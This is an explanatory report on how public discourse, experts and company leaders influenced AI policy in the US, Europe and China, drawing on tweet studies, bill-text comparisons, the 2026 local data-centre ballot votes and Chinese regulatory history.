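A senator who speaks about AI a week after a surge of public worry may be responding to the public, or may have seen the same news as everyone else. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) notes that Google searches about AI rose steeply as soon as OpenAI released ChatGPT. An event like this is a common cause that can make the public, the press and politicians all pay more attention to AI, even if none of them influences the others.

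Influence can also run from politicians to the public. Reporters cover Congress every day, so a senator who announces a hearing can create news that people react to. People may discuss the hearing before it takes place, which would make it look as if public discussion had prompted the hearing.

To measure how much discourse influenced policy, researchers have to estimate what a government would have done after the same events if the public had been less concerned.

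### Schiff's study of tweets

The most direct statistical test of this for AI is still Schiff's. He measured public attention using 4.9 million tweets from 2017 to 2019 with the hashtag #AI, and compared them with 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress and 5,773 New York Times articles that mentioned artificial intelligence. He counted weekly totals for AI in general and for the innovation, ethics and competition frames.

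In his simpler analysis, he tested whether Congress tweeted more about AI in the same weeks as the public did, after adjusting for trends. When public attention was one standard deviation higher (roughly the typical distance of a weekly total from the average), members of Congress sent 1.49 more tweets about AI that week, a 22.4 percent increase over their weekly average of 6.66.

| Tweets about | Change in Congress's tweets when the public tweets more | Change in the public's tweets when Congress tweets more |
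|---|---|---|
| AI in general | 22.4% (p = 0.003) | 2.4% (p = 0.002) |
| Innovation | 20.2% (p = 0.015) | 1.7% (p = 0.042) |
| Ethics | 13.1% (p = 0.149) | 2.8% (p = 0.161) |
| Competition | 3.7% (p = 0.733) | 1.4% (p = 0.694) |

The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least this strong. Researchers usually call a result significant if the p-value is below 0.05.

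A same-week comparison can't show which group influenced the other, although Schiff takes the gap between 22.4 and 2.4 percent as a sign that influence ran mainly from the public to Congress. The p-values in the two columns are nearly identical, as one would expect if both columns describe a single correlation. The percentages probably differ because Congress's weekly total (fewer than seven tweets) varies much more relative to its average than the public's (about 31,000).

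Schiff's other method, vector autoregression, is better suited to the question. It predicts each group's attention from its own recent past and from the recent past of the other groups. With one week of past data, the equation for Congress would be:

Congress this week = a + b × Congress last week + c × public last week + d × news last week + error

The important number is c. If it is clearly above zero, last week's public attention helps predict Congress's attention this week, even after allowing for what Congress and the newspaper were already doing. The full model has matching equations for the public and the news, so a researcher can compare influence in every direction.

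Using two weeks of past data, Schiff still found that public attention predicted later attention in Congress, but that congressional attention did not predict later public attention. The evidence that attention in the New York Times predicted later attention in Congress was borderline. Public attention accounted for about 9 to 10 percent of the variance in Congress's attention. The newspaper, Congress's own earlier attention and factors outside the model accounted for the rest.

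Vector autoregression shows which group moved first, but that group did not necessarily cause the others to move. If a company releases an alarming model on a Monday, enthusiasts might tweet about it that evening and congressional offices might put out statements the following week. The analysis would show the public leading Congress, although both were reacting to the release. Schiff warns against a strictly causal reading for this reason, but he also thinks politicians probably heard little about AI except through the media and the public. That seems optimistic, because companies and agencies also brief politicians directly.

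His most striking conclusion is that Congress listened to the public about innovation but not about ethics. The figures in the table support this only weakly. A rough calculation from the p-value puts the ethics effect between about −5 and +31 percent, so it could be zero or larger than the innovation effect. The trends are more persuasive. Ethics grew from almost none of Congress's AI tweets to about half, while its share of public tweets rose only from 5 or 6 percent to 8 percent. Members of Congress evidently got most of their interest in ethics elsewhere.

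The study also measures a very early step in policymaking. Tweeting takes a politician almost no effort, and a member who tweets about AI may never sponsor a bill on it. The people who use the hashtag #AI aren't typical voters either. Schiff notes that politically engaged Twitter users tend to be younger, more educated and more often male than the general population, although the same is true of many people who contact their representatives. The data end almost three years before ChatGPT's release, at a time when few Americans had any reason to call their senator about AI.

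### Which part of the public does Congress follow?

Barberá, Casas and colleagues (2019) used the same method in *Who Leads?* to study 46 political issues, none of them AI. They analysed 651,116 tweets by members of the 2013–2014 Congress and divided the public into groups. Party supporters were users who followed at least three members of Congress from one party and none from the other. The attentive public were users who followed major news outlets, and a random sample of American users represented the general public.

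Barberá and colleagues found that when a party's supporters devoted 10 percentage points more of their attention to an issue for one day, that party's members of Congress gave it about 3 points more in total over the next 15 days. The same increase among the general public was followed by an increase of about 2 points among Democrats in Congress and 1.5 among Republicans. These figures overstate the general public's influence, because ordinary users rarely shift that much attention to a political issue. News outlets led Congress more than they followed it. The researchers acknowledge they cannot rule out a hidden common cause.

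Schiff's finding that the public leads on AI appears to conflict with this, but people who tweet with an AI hashtag resemble the attentive public more than the general public. Both studies are consistent with Congress responding mainly to people who already follow a subject. If so, a poll majority made up mostly of people who don't follow AI would have much less influence than its size suggests.

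The Swedish study by Bruinsma and colleagues does include the first year after ChatGPT's release. They searched leading newspapers from 2000 to October 2023 and found 74 opinion articles that were really about AI. Academics wrote 31 of them and politicians 14. Eleven articles were mainly about long-term risks such as human extinction. A single mathematician wrote four of those, and politicians wrote none. The researchers conclude that academics rather than politicians are leading the debate.

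The study is good evidence of who argues about AI in Swedish newspapers, although editors choose whose articles to print. It doesn't measure policy, so it can't show whether any politician changed position after reading one of the articles. Sweden is also a difficult place to look for an effect, because its main rules on AI come from the EU.

*Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) used a language model to analyse about 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026. Attention to AI rose, but speeches about AI and work were still under 1 percent of the total in 2026. When politicians proposed a response to AI's effects on work, 55.2 percent of the mentions concerned investment and adoption, 21.8 percent regulation, 20.6 percent training and 2.3 percent compensation.

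Other research has found that workers at risk from automation are more likely to support radical-right parties. Yet Chueri and Törnberg find that these parties mostly favour adopting AI, so they are not simply repeating the worries their voters would be expected to have. Parties in government are also more positive about AI than parties in opposition, even after allowing for ideology. A country's politicians could therefore start talking differently about AI after an election without any change in public opinion.

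The study does not track public or media attention alongside the speeches, so it can't show who led whom. *Who sets the AI Agenda?*, a conference paper from April 2026, compares how the president and Congress discuss AI but not how the public does. No published study seems to have repeated Schiff's test with data from after 2022.

### Process tracing

In process tracing, a researcher reconstructs one decision step by step. The researcher works out which documents, dates and statements should exist if each explanation were true, then looks for them. A date can rule out an explanation, because a cause must come before its effect. A private memo in which a minister cites an open letter would be much stronger evidence than a speech that cites it, because the minister would have less reason to perform for an audience.

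Researchers can trace the influences on each provision of a law separately instead of looking for one cause of the whole law. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* credits ChatGPT with changing the EU's AI Act, but it also describes lobbying by large technology companies, by the German open-source group LAION, and by French President Emmanuel Macron, who wanted exemptions for open-source developers such as Mistral. ChatGPT could explain why legislators added duties for general-purpose models, while lobbying more plausibly explains exemptions. Dates can also rule out some causes, since the pause letter can't have prompted the draft duties that Tudorache and Benifei circulated before it came out.

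The typical error is to accept the first good story, as many outlets did when they credited a *Mission: Impossible* film with Biden's executive order. Researchers can also rely too much on public records. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) lists who testified at the Senate's AI oversight hearings in 2023 and 2024 and identifies the assumptions they shared. This helps establish which ideas senators heard in public. But a researcher who used only hearings would probably overestimate the witnesses' influence and underestimate that of people who met senators privately.

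### Experiments on legislators

An experiment avoids the problem of a common cause by randomly choosing which legislators receive a message. In the 2021 email experiment on state legislators, for example, any news about AI that week reached all the groups alike.

A small response, such as a click, doesn't show that discourse influenced a law, though people often treat it as if it did. An email to one office is also very different from a year of national alarm, which reaches every legislator and leaves no unexposed group for comparison.

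Experiments can also measure behaviour more serious than clicks, such as how legislators vote. In 2008 the political scientists Daniel Butler and David Nickerson sent randomly chosen New Mexico legislators poll results from their own districts on a spending proposal. Those legislators became more likely to vote in line with local opinion. A similar experiment on an AI bill would be more informative than another count of clicks, although it would test the effect of public opinion rather than public alarm.

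### Comparing bills with advocates' drafts

If a bill repeats the wording of a campaign group's draft, the group probably influenced it. *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,804 state and federal bills from January 2023 to mid-April 2025 with three drafts. One reportedly came from Workday, a human resources company. The others came from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law and the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group that writes model laws for states. A bill counted as highly similar if it closely matched at least ten of a draft's sentences.

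| Draft | Similar bills in 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to mid-April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' Committee | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Workday | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| ALEC | 0 | 2 | 2 |

There were only 25 matches among 1,804 bills. The clearest is the federal AI Civil Rights Act of 2024, which follows the Lawyers' Committee's draft almost sentence by sentence but omits the draft's data security section.

Public discourse may have helped reduce the number of bills resembling Workday's draft. Journalists exposed the similarities in early 2024, and advocates campaigned against the draft. Pham and colleagues suggest that these efforts may have contributed to the decline. But a fall from five bills to one is small, and the 2025 count covers less than four months.

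The typical error in this method is to assume that if two texts are similar, one copied the other. The Lawyers' Committee released its draft in December 2023, yet four bills from that year resemble it. Their sponsors may have seen an early version or amended the bills later, but the draft and the bills may also have borrowed from the same older text. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty*, Kim studied more than 600 state AI bills from 2017 to 2025 and found that much of the similarity came from routine practices, such as legislators reintroducing their own failed bills. *Patterns of Textual Similarity in U.S. State AI Legislation*, a 2026 conference paper, found that copying between states was rare and mostly limited to definitions.

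Text comparison can also miss influence when a legislator adopts a group's idea but puts it in new words. The method is much better at detecting the influence of organised groups than that of public opinion, because the public doesn't write model bills.

### Comparing places with similar opinions

If people in two states have similar opinions about AI but the states have very different laws, opinion can't explain the difference. Public concern might still be necessary for a law to pass, but something else must determine whether it leads to one.

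*Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) comes fairly close to this comparison. It looks for combinations of conditions that separate states with many AI bills from states with few. Democratic-leaning states with younger populations introduced many bills, as did states with high incomes and Democratic governors. Republican-leaning states and states with older, poorer populations introduced few.

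They did not measure what residents think about AI. National polls show that majorities in both parties favor stricter AI rules, so party control probably explains more of the gap between New York and West Virginia than opinion on AI does. Confirming this would require proper state polls.

The typical error in comparing places is to credit one difference when they differ in many ways. Denford and colleagues use five conditions, which allow 32 combinations for only 50 states, so a few unusual states can determine a result. They also measure the outcome by counting bills introduced, but the conditions that lead to many bills may not lead to laws. Kim found that bills were less likely to pass in states with larger economies, and more likely to pass if their sponsors were politically aligned with both the legislature and the governor.

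### A study that could answer the question for 2023 to 2026

The best way to deal with common causes would be to compare legislators in the same month. Every member of Congress heard about Anthropic's Mythos model in April 2026, so the announcement alone can't explain why some reacted more than others. A researcher could measure how much attention to AI rose in each member's state and check whether members from the states with the largest increases did more about AI in the following months.

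Local events could still bias the results. A plan for a data centre, for example, might worry residents and their senator independently. To avoid this, the study could use accidental differences in news coverage. The economists Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg did this in a 2007 study of foreign disasters, which found that the US government was less likely to send relief when a disaster coincided with other big news, such as the Olympics. For AI, a researcher could look at states where a local team's championship run pushed an AI story out of the news. If legislators from those states then did less about AI than their colleagues, public attention probably mattered. A hurricane would be a worse choice because it would also occupy the legislators.

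A simple check is whether next month's public attention "predicts" this month's policy. If it does, the public may be reacting to policy, or something else may be driving both.

| What to measure | Possible data | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Public attention in each state | Internet searches, local news, social media posts | X ended free access to its data in 2023 |
| Salience in each state | One poll question, repeated monthly | National polls include too few people from small states |
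| What officials learned privately | Calendars, briefing records, interviews | Much of it is secret |
| Attention in Congress | Speeches, hearing questions, bills sponsored | Members may talk about AI without acting |
| Policy | Bill versions, votes, enacted duties | Someone has to judge how strict each provision is |

Some of these data already exist. The *C-QUERI* dataset (2025) matches questions in congressional hearings with witnesses' answers, and the AGORA archive holds the texts of many AI laws and bills. But counting documents would be a poor way to measure policy. *Regulate, Promote, or Study?* (Langehennig and Roney, 2026) found that one in four state AI bills only sets up a task force, study or report. Researchers should therefore record separately whether each measure creates a duty, a penalty and a regulator with the power to enforce it.

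Congress has passed too few AI laws for researchers to explain statistically why some bills become law. The states have passed several hundred since 2023, so researchers could run the same comparison on state legislators and follow bills through to enactment. For single decisions such as Trump's June 2026 order, they would still need process tracing, using successive drafts and interviews with people on both sides.

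The most serious gap is in data on salience. Statistical models can estimate opinion in each state from national polls, but they partly assume that similar people think alike wherever they live, which would hide the local differences the study depends on. Congressional offices log many of the calls and letters they receive from constituents. These logs would be a good substitute, but the offices rarely publish them.

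## Did experts and company leaders matter more than the general public?

Political scientists debated whose opinion influences policy long before AI became a political issue. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page reported that average Americans have little or no independent influence on federal policy. They collected 1,779 poll questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked whether people favoured a specific policy change. For each question, they estimated support among people at the middle and at the 90th percentile of the income distribution, and identified which powerful interest groups were on each side. They then checked whether the government made the change within four years.

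The numbers below show roughly how much the chance of a change, on a scale from 0 to 1 (certainty), rises as a group's support goes from its lowest level to its highest.

| Whose support | Tested alone | All three in one model |
|---|---|---|
| Middle-income citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Affluent citizens | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Middle-income citizens seem to have a lot of influence only when the model excludes the other two groups. Their views are correlated with those of affluent citizens (0.78), and the combined model assigns nearly all of the shared effect to the affluent. All three measures together explain only about 7 percent of the variation in outcomes, so the model leaves out most of what determines whether a policy passes.

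Critics point to the same overlap. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien reanalyzed the data in *When do the Rich Win?* and found that majorities of the two income groups agreed on about 90 percent of the questions. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 98 times and the middle-income group 87 times, a gap that could easily be chance. Enns argues in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* that even where the two groups' support differs, policy ends up about where it would if politicians followed the middle class and ignored the affluent. Gilens and Page had anticipated part of this, writing that ordinary citizens can often get what they want without having any effect on the outcome, if elites who happen to agree with them prevail.

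Neither side was studying anything like AI. The "affluent" people in the data had household incomes of about $146,000 in 2012 dollars, so they resembled successful professionals more than AI company leaders such as Sam Altman. Still, the dispute suggests looking at policies on which these groups disagree. Voters, experts and the large platforms all supported the TAKE IT DOWN Act, so that law is not evidence of whose opinion counted. Opinions diverge more over compulsory rules that would slow AI development. Large majorities of the public want such rules, while company heads and investors are divided over them.

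If Gilens and Page are right, those majorities will achieve little until enough influential people join them. If their critics are right, the public should win nearly half of such disagreements, but in 67 of the middle group's 87 wins, it opposed a change and the change failed. When it wanted a change that the affluent opposed, it got the change only 20 times out of 78. A testing requirement for frontier models would be a change, so even on the optimistic reading the public has poor odds against a united elite. It has better odds against a proposal like the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws, which it only needed Congress to reject.

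### How experts and companies reach decision-makers

The scientists' statements of 2023 gave Rishi Sunak and others a public reason to act, but the effect of scientists' testimony is harder to see. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell warned a Senate subcommittee about advanced AI in July 2023, and its leaders proposed a licensing law two months later. But Altman had suggested licensing to the same senators before Bengio and Russell testified.

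California offers better evidence on experts' influence. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited scientists in the field, supported SB 1047, while Fei-Fei Li publicly opposed it. Experts did influence the text of SB 53, but Newsom had chosen them, and he picked Li to help lead the group after vetoing SB 1047.

Company heads often speak directly to political leaders. The most convincing case of this influencing policy is the phone calls of May 2026, because Trump cancelled the signing of his testing order almost immediately afterwards, as the callers had wanted. A meeting alone is much weaker evidence of influence. Sunak met three company heads in May 2023, but many other politicians also held such meetings and then took no action.

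Companies and their investors can also spend money on elections. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) puts spending by AI-focused political groups in the 2026 midterms at $72.3 million, of which opponents of strict regulation spent $27.9 million and groups that favour tougher rules spent $44.4 million. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were major donors to Leading the Future, which wants one federal law to override state laws. The group lost all three competitive general-election races it entered. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, whose network supports binding rules for frontier developers. The network's Democratic candidates won, but most of its Republican candidates lost.

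These results follow the Democratic wave so closely that it's hard to see any separate effect of the money. The spending may affect policy if members of Congress fear becoming the next target, but that is only plausible so far. The totals show that the industry was paying for both sides of the argument.

Advisers get less attention than chief executives but may have more influence over the wording of rules. Politico reported in October 2023 that the Horizon Institute for Public Service was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Most of Horizon's money came from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation whose main funders are the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Technology companies were helping to pay for a separate group of AI fellows in the Senate through the American Association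 for the Advancement of Science.

That December, Politico reported that researchers at RAND, a think tank that had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, had helped draft the reporting requirements in Biden's executive order. RAND confirmed that its staff had been involved. This is some of the best evidence for any of these channels because it connects specific people to a provision. It also makes the public debate of 2023 a less likely source of the order's rules on frontier models.

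In Britain, some outside experts took official positions. The advisory board of the government's AI taskforce included Bengio and Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who later led safety at the American AI Safety Institute. Senior national security officials also sat on the board, so the researchers weren't alone in encouraging the taskforce to look at extreme risks.

Staff who speak out usually have no such access. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for the right to warn the public about risks. SB 53 later gave whistleblowers at frontier companies some protection. The letter may have helped, although SB 1047 had contained similar protections. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 also worked through publicity, so staff who speak out depend on the public taking an interest.

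### Did these networks steer attention to distant risks?

Critics quoted in Politico's reports accused the Open Philanthropy network of drawing Congress's attention towards speculative catastrophes and away from existing harms such as bias and misinformation. They also suspected that licensing would protect the leading AI companies from competitors, and pointed out Open Philanthropy's ties to some of those companies. It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

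Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme did not exist to promote particular policies. But a foundation can affect policy without instructing its fellows, just by paying for people who already share its concerns. A more persuasive reply is that Congress did not act as the critics feared. It passed a law on fake sexual images but none on licensing, and federal documents mention discrimination far more often than AI systems that pursue their own goals.

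The word "distant" also looks less accurate now. By April 2026 the Treasury secretary was calling in bankers to discuss what a new model could do to their software. The critics were right that a few donors had a lot of influence over who advised the government on frontier AI, and the RAND case supports this. There is much less evidence that the donors' priorities displaced other priorities.

### Local officials changed their minds too

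If only experts and company leaders mattered, we would expect officials' views to change separately from the public's. The best survey on this is *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), which covered 524 elected officials from counties, towns and townships in the spring of 2022 and 504 a year later, after ChatGPT's release.

Support for regulating AI among the officials rose from 56 to 74 percent. It rose from 43 to 68 percent among Republicans and from 75 to 84 percent among Democrats, which halved the gap between the parties from 32 points to 16. The officials also became more pessimistic about AI's overall effect up to 2100. In 2022 they were almost evenly divided on whether it would be good or bad, but by 2023, 55 percent held a negative view and 22 percent a positive one.

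The public was also growing more concerned about AI. Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about it rose from 38 percent in December 2022 to 52 percent in August 2023. Councillors had presumably also tried ChatGPT and read about the pause letter, so this rise doesn't mean that voters persuaded them. Hatz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out other influences during that year.

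The Republican shift might help explain why so many Republican governors and attorneys general opposed the moratorium on state AI laws in 2025. But the survey included no state officials, and it ended before Trump made opposition to AI rules a party position. So few state legislators answered the separate survey by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff that it provides little basis for comparison.

Support for regulation was also easy to express because most of these officials did not expect to have to act. In the survey, 52 percent felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, and 57 percent thought they were unlikely to make any in the next few years, not anticipating decisions about data centres.

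### The data-centre votes of November 2026

On 3 November 2026, voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot contests (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures*). They approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and defeated 13 that would have helped or endorsed them. The measures included five complete bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. Nine of the 41 measures were advisory, and 31 of the 32 binding votes went against the industry.

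The press reported several other totals, mostly because people were counting different things. *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026) includes six votes from earlier in the year, while *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026) adds three that were still to come. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) covers only 3 November, but its own list draws on local reporting and county election offices as well as Ballotpedia, the source of the other counts, so it probably includes a few questions that Ballotpedia left out. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* used Redbud's figures the day after the vote, when some results were missing.

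| Total | Counted by | Votes covered | Against data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | Bonatesta | 3 November | 40 |
| 45 | Redbud Consulting | 3 November | 39 won or leading; 5 without results |
| 47 | McCauley | 2026 up to 13 November | 46 |
| 50 | Montminy | 2026, with three December votes | All of the first 47 except one |

The one exception in November was Harwood, a North Dakota town of about 940 people, which rejected an extra review for large developments (Political Wire's *One Town in America Voted in Favor of Data Centers* (2026)). The industry then won in Clarksville, Arkansas, on 1 December, when voters approved up to $55 billion in bonds for a data centre already under construction (Platt's *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town* (2026)). Clarksville voted on two measures, so the tally for the year stood at 46 of 49 in early December, with votes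 in Hollis, Maine, and Mandan, North Dakota, still to come.

These towns are not a random sample. A September count found that residents' petitions had put 31 of 38 measures on the ballot, and people don't usually petition against something their neighbours want. Still, opposition extends beyond places with a ballot measure. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71 percent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*).

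### Why voters could act directly

Local governments usually control what people can build on a site, so residents who oppose a data centre don't have to persuade Congress, or even their state. MultiState reports that after Maine's governor vetoed a statewide moratorium, opponents elsewhere turned to local ballot measures. Three Maine towns passed their own moratoriums in November.

People can also see the costs of data centres, and form opinions about them, without understanding how a language model works. Voters complained about electricity and water use, noise, and land use. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) describes anger in Texas at a tax exemption for data centres that was projected to cost nearly $3.3 billion. An organiser in El Paso said rural voters had noticed that the officials closing their schools for lack of money were giving billions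 to data centres.

Finally, a small number of people can force a local vote. In Clarksville, opponents collected 425 signatures for each of the two measures. A proposed amendment to Ohio's constitution to ban large data centres statewide needed 413,487 and missed the deadline. The United States has no national ballot initiative, so people who want safety tests for frontier models can't bypass Congress in this way.

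The quiet lobbying that works in Washington is also much less use against a whole town that already dislikes the project.

### Were these votes about AI risk?

The votes on data centers were mostly not about AI itself. Redbud Consulting counted ballot questions on bans, limits on electricity use, zoning changes and agreements with developers, among other types, and all of them are about buildings. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, attributes the results to anger over utility costs and pollution. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, does list the rapid expansion of AI infrastructure among voters' concerns. Some people who fear AI itself surely voted for a ban because it was the only AI question on their ballot, but no one seems to have measured how many.

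Local bans on data centers probably have little direct effect on frontier AI too. A company that can't build in one Ohio town can try another town or state, and a ban imposes no requirements on models run elsewhere. If enough places refused data centers, computing power would become scarcer and more expensive, but a few dozen towns are far too few to cause that.

The political effect may be larger. Opposition to data centres had already brought Trump to the industry's defence by August, according to *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand* (Levy, 2026). In Ohio, Democrat Sherrod Brown called Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers" and won his seat. Democrats won in many places that year, so data centres may not have decided the race, but other candidates will have noticed the slogan.

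### Who influenced what

On frontier AI, experts and company leaders have mattered more than the general public. Experts and advisers supplied much of the content of the rules, as in SB 53 and the reporting rule in Biden's order. Company leaders had more influence over how strict the rules were and when they arrived. The evidence for this is good in a few cases and thin elsewhere, partly because successful private lobbying leaves few records.

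The public has been most effective at stopping things, as one would expect from Branham and colleagues' figures. The data-centre votes are very strong evidence of this because voters made the decisions themselves. The defeat of the moratorium on state laws is weaker evidence because state officials also fought the moratorium.

Public concern plausibly also made politicians more willing to listen to experts, but nobody has shown that it did. Sunak would have found it harder to hold a summit on catastrophic risk if voters had thought the idea ridiculous. It is equally uncertain whether anger about data centres will lead to stricter rules on the AI models that run in them.

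## How does public concern reach policy in China, compared with democracies?

People in China cannot vote on data centres or vote a party out of power over its AI policy. Public anger has still changed Chinese AI rules, but mostly on issues where officials already wanted to regulate.

*China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) traces provisions of China's finished AI rules back to their origins and finds that they often came from an academic or a think tank. Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, therefore disagrees with the foreign observers who often assume that Xi Jinping simply orders the rules. Xi set the direction and left the details to others. In a 2018 speech, for example, he called for AI that was safe, reliable and controllable. No official would adopt a rule that contradicted his stated wishes.

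### How the Cyberspace Administration makes a rule

Most Chinese AI rules come from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which belongs to both the Party and the government and exists mainly to control online content. The order varies, but a rule usually goes through these steps:

1. Scholars, journalists, think tanks and companies argue about a problem and propose remedies.
2. Party leaders approve the subject. In December 2020 the Central Committee included recommendation algorithms and deepfakes in a long list of matters for regulation by 2025, after the CAC had spent years establishing itself as the regulator for both.
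3. A bureau of the CAC writes a draft with outside experts, sometimes more than a hundred of them.
4. The bureau sends the draft to the rest of the CAC and then to other ministries.
5. The CAC publishes the draft for comment by companies, experts and citizens.
6. After another round with the ministries, the CAC issues the final rule, often jointly with some of them.

Ministries that sign the final rule can add their own concerns. The antitrust regulator, for instance, co-signed the rule on recommendation algorithms, and the final text included a new ban on using algorithms for unfair competition. These rules are binding, although no legislature votes on them.

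| Rule | What came before it | Draft | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | Party criticism of a news app from 2016; outcry over delivery riders in 2020 | August 2021 | March 2022 |
| Deep synthesis (AI-generated media) | Face-swapping controversies in 2019 | January 2022 | January 2023 |
| Generative AI | ChatGPT | April 2023 | August 2023 |
| Labelling of AI-generated content | Label requirements in earlier rules | September 2024 | September 2025 |
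| Companion chatbots | Rapid growth of companion apps | December 2025 | July 2026 |

### The delivery riders

In September 2020 the magazine Renwu published a long investigation of China's roughly 6 million food delivery riders. Two companies, Meituan and Ele.me, controlled 98 percent of the market. Their algorithms set delivery times so short that riders ran red lights and rode against traffic, and some died. The article, which relied heavily on fieldwork by Chinese sociologists, went viral, and state media joined in the criticism.

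The following July, seven agencies told the platforms to set delivery times with a "moderate algorithm" instead of the strictest one. In August the CAC published its draft on recommendation algorithms, which required companies to protect the pay and rest of workers whose schedules an algorithm sets. Advisers involved in the drafting told Sheehan that the Renwu article and the outcry had led to this provision (*Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, 2024). The evidence for this link is better than any for a link between the open letters of 2023 and Biden's executive order.

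The rest of the rule arose instead from the Party's concern that algorithms were taking over its role in choosing which news people saw. In December 2016 Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, told an interviewer that his popular news app, Toutiao, did not need an editor-in-chief and should not try to teach its users values. The People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, rebutted him that month and ran three more attacks on recommendation algorithms in September 2017. In 2018 the CAC had app stores block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks.

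The Party wanted to control recommendation algorithms well before the public became angry about delivery times. The outcry explains one provision of the rule that has little to do with the CAC's usual work. The timing also helped, because Xi's "common prosperity" campaign against inequality was giving regulators a reason to punish large technology companies. Officials might have ignored the same outcry in 2016.

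The riders themselves had no say. Police often detained the leaders of their strikes, and the authorities arrested a prominent labour organiser soon after an unpaid rider set himself on fire in January 2021. The companies loosened their time limits, but Sheehan cites anecdotal evidence that the work remained gruelling.

### Zao and deep synthesis

In August 2019, a face-swapping app called Zao became the most downloaded app in Apple's Chinese store within days. Users and journalists worried about privacy and fake videos. By November, the CAC and two other bodies had issued a rule that banned using deep learning to make fake news and required conspicuous labels on fabricated video and audio. Sheehan thinks the rule was probably a response to the outcry over Zao, and considers it hasty and its requirements vague. An analysis reposted on the CAC's website praised the agency for meeting "the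 urgent demands of the broad masses", but the agency would have had reason to repost such praise whatever its motives for the rule.

The connection between Zao and the fuller 2022 rule is weaker. Early in 2019, months before Zao came out, the CAC asked an industry alliance to set up a committee on AI and online content, and deepfakes became one of the committee's first subjects. Public concern probably led the CAC to issue a stopgap rule sooner, while the CAC kept working on the issue for the next three years because of its own concern about fabricated content.

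A company had more influence over the wording of the 2022 rule. In May 2020 the research institute of Tencent, which owns WeChat, published a report that said the term "deepfake" was unscientific and stigmatised the technology, and proposed "deep synthesis" instead. State media had never used the phrase before then, but by January 2022 it was in the title of the CAC's draft. Tencent may not have been entirely pleased with the draft, since it also covered many of the harmless uses described in the report, including generated text and image enhancement.

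### Chatbots

ChatGPT came out five days after the CAC and two ministries signed the deep-synthesis rule, and the CAC soon decided it needed another. Its April 2023 draft required training data and chatbots' answers to be "true and accurate", which no developer could guarantee. Scholars and companies debated the draft intensely, and the version issued in July was much less restrictive. Officials also wanted China to lead the world in AI, so the critics were partly asking for something the state already wanted.

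The CAC then tightened the system without rewriting the rule. Developers had to file details of their models in a public registry of algorithms, and officials began to accept a filing only once they were satisfied that the model was safe. Registration became something close to a licence, which no American law requires for a frontier model. But much of the checking concerned political content. A draft standard from October 2023 required acceptable answers to more than 90 percent of sensitive prompts, on subjects such as ideology, politics and race.

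The rule on companion chatbots has less to do with censorship. The draft aimed to prevent addiction and other psychological harm from products that interact emotionally with people (Singer and Sheehan, 2026, *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*). Five agencies adopted the final version on 10 April 2026, and it took effect on 15 July, according to Digital Policy Alert. Providers that break the rule are liable (Duball, *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*). Tech Jacks Solutions' *China Sets July 15 Deadline for Companion AI Compliance* reports that the agencies narrowed the final rule to services offering sustained emotional interaction, which excludes customer-service bots and productivity tools.

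There is less evidence of public influence here than in the other cases. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* describes a heated discussion in China, but the draft rules prompted it. The regulators may have heard from worried parents, noticed how fast the apps were growing or read about the American teenagers who had died. Chinese officials do follow foreign debates. When the CAC was planning its algorithm registry, one of its advisers pointed to a directory of algorithms used by New York City's agencies.

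### How warnings of catastrophe travel

There is little sign that the Chinese public pressed for action on loss of control. Scientists raised the subject. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed the 2023 Statement on AI Risk, and the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao wrote a 2024 article with Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton on extreme risks. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* follows three other leading researchers because people like them help supply the ideas behind Chinese policy.

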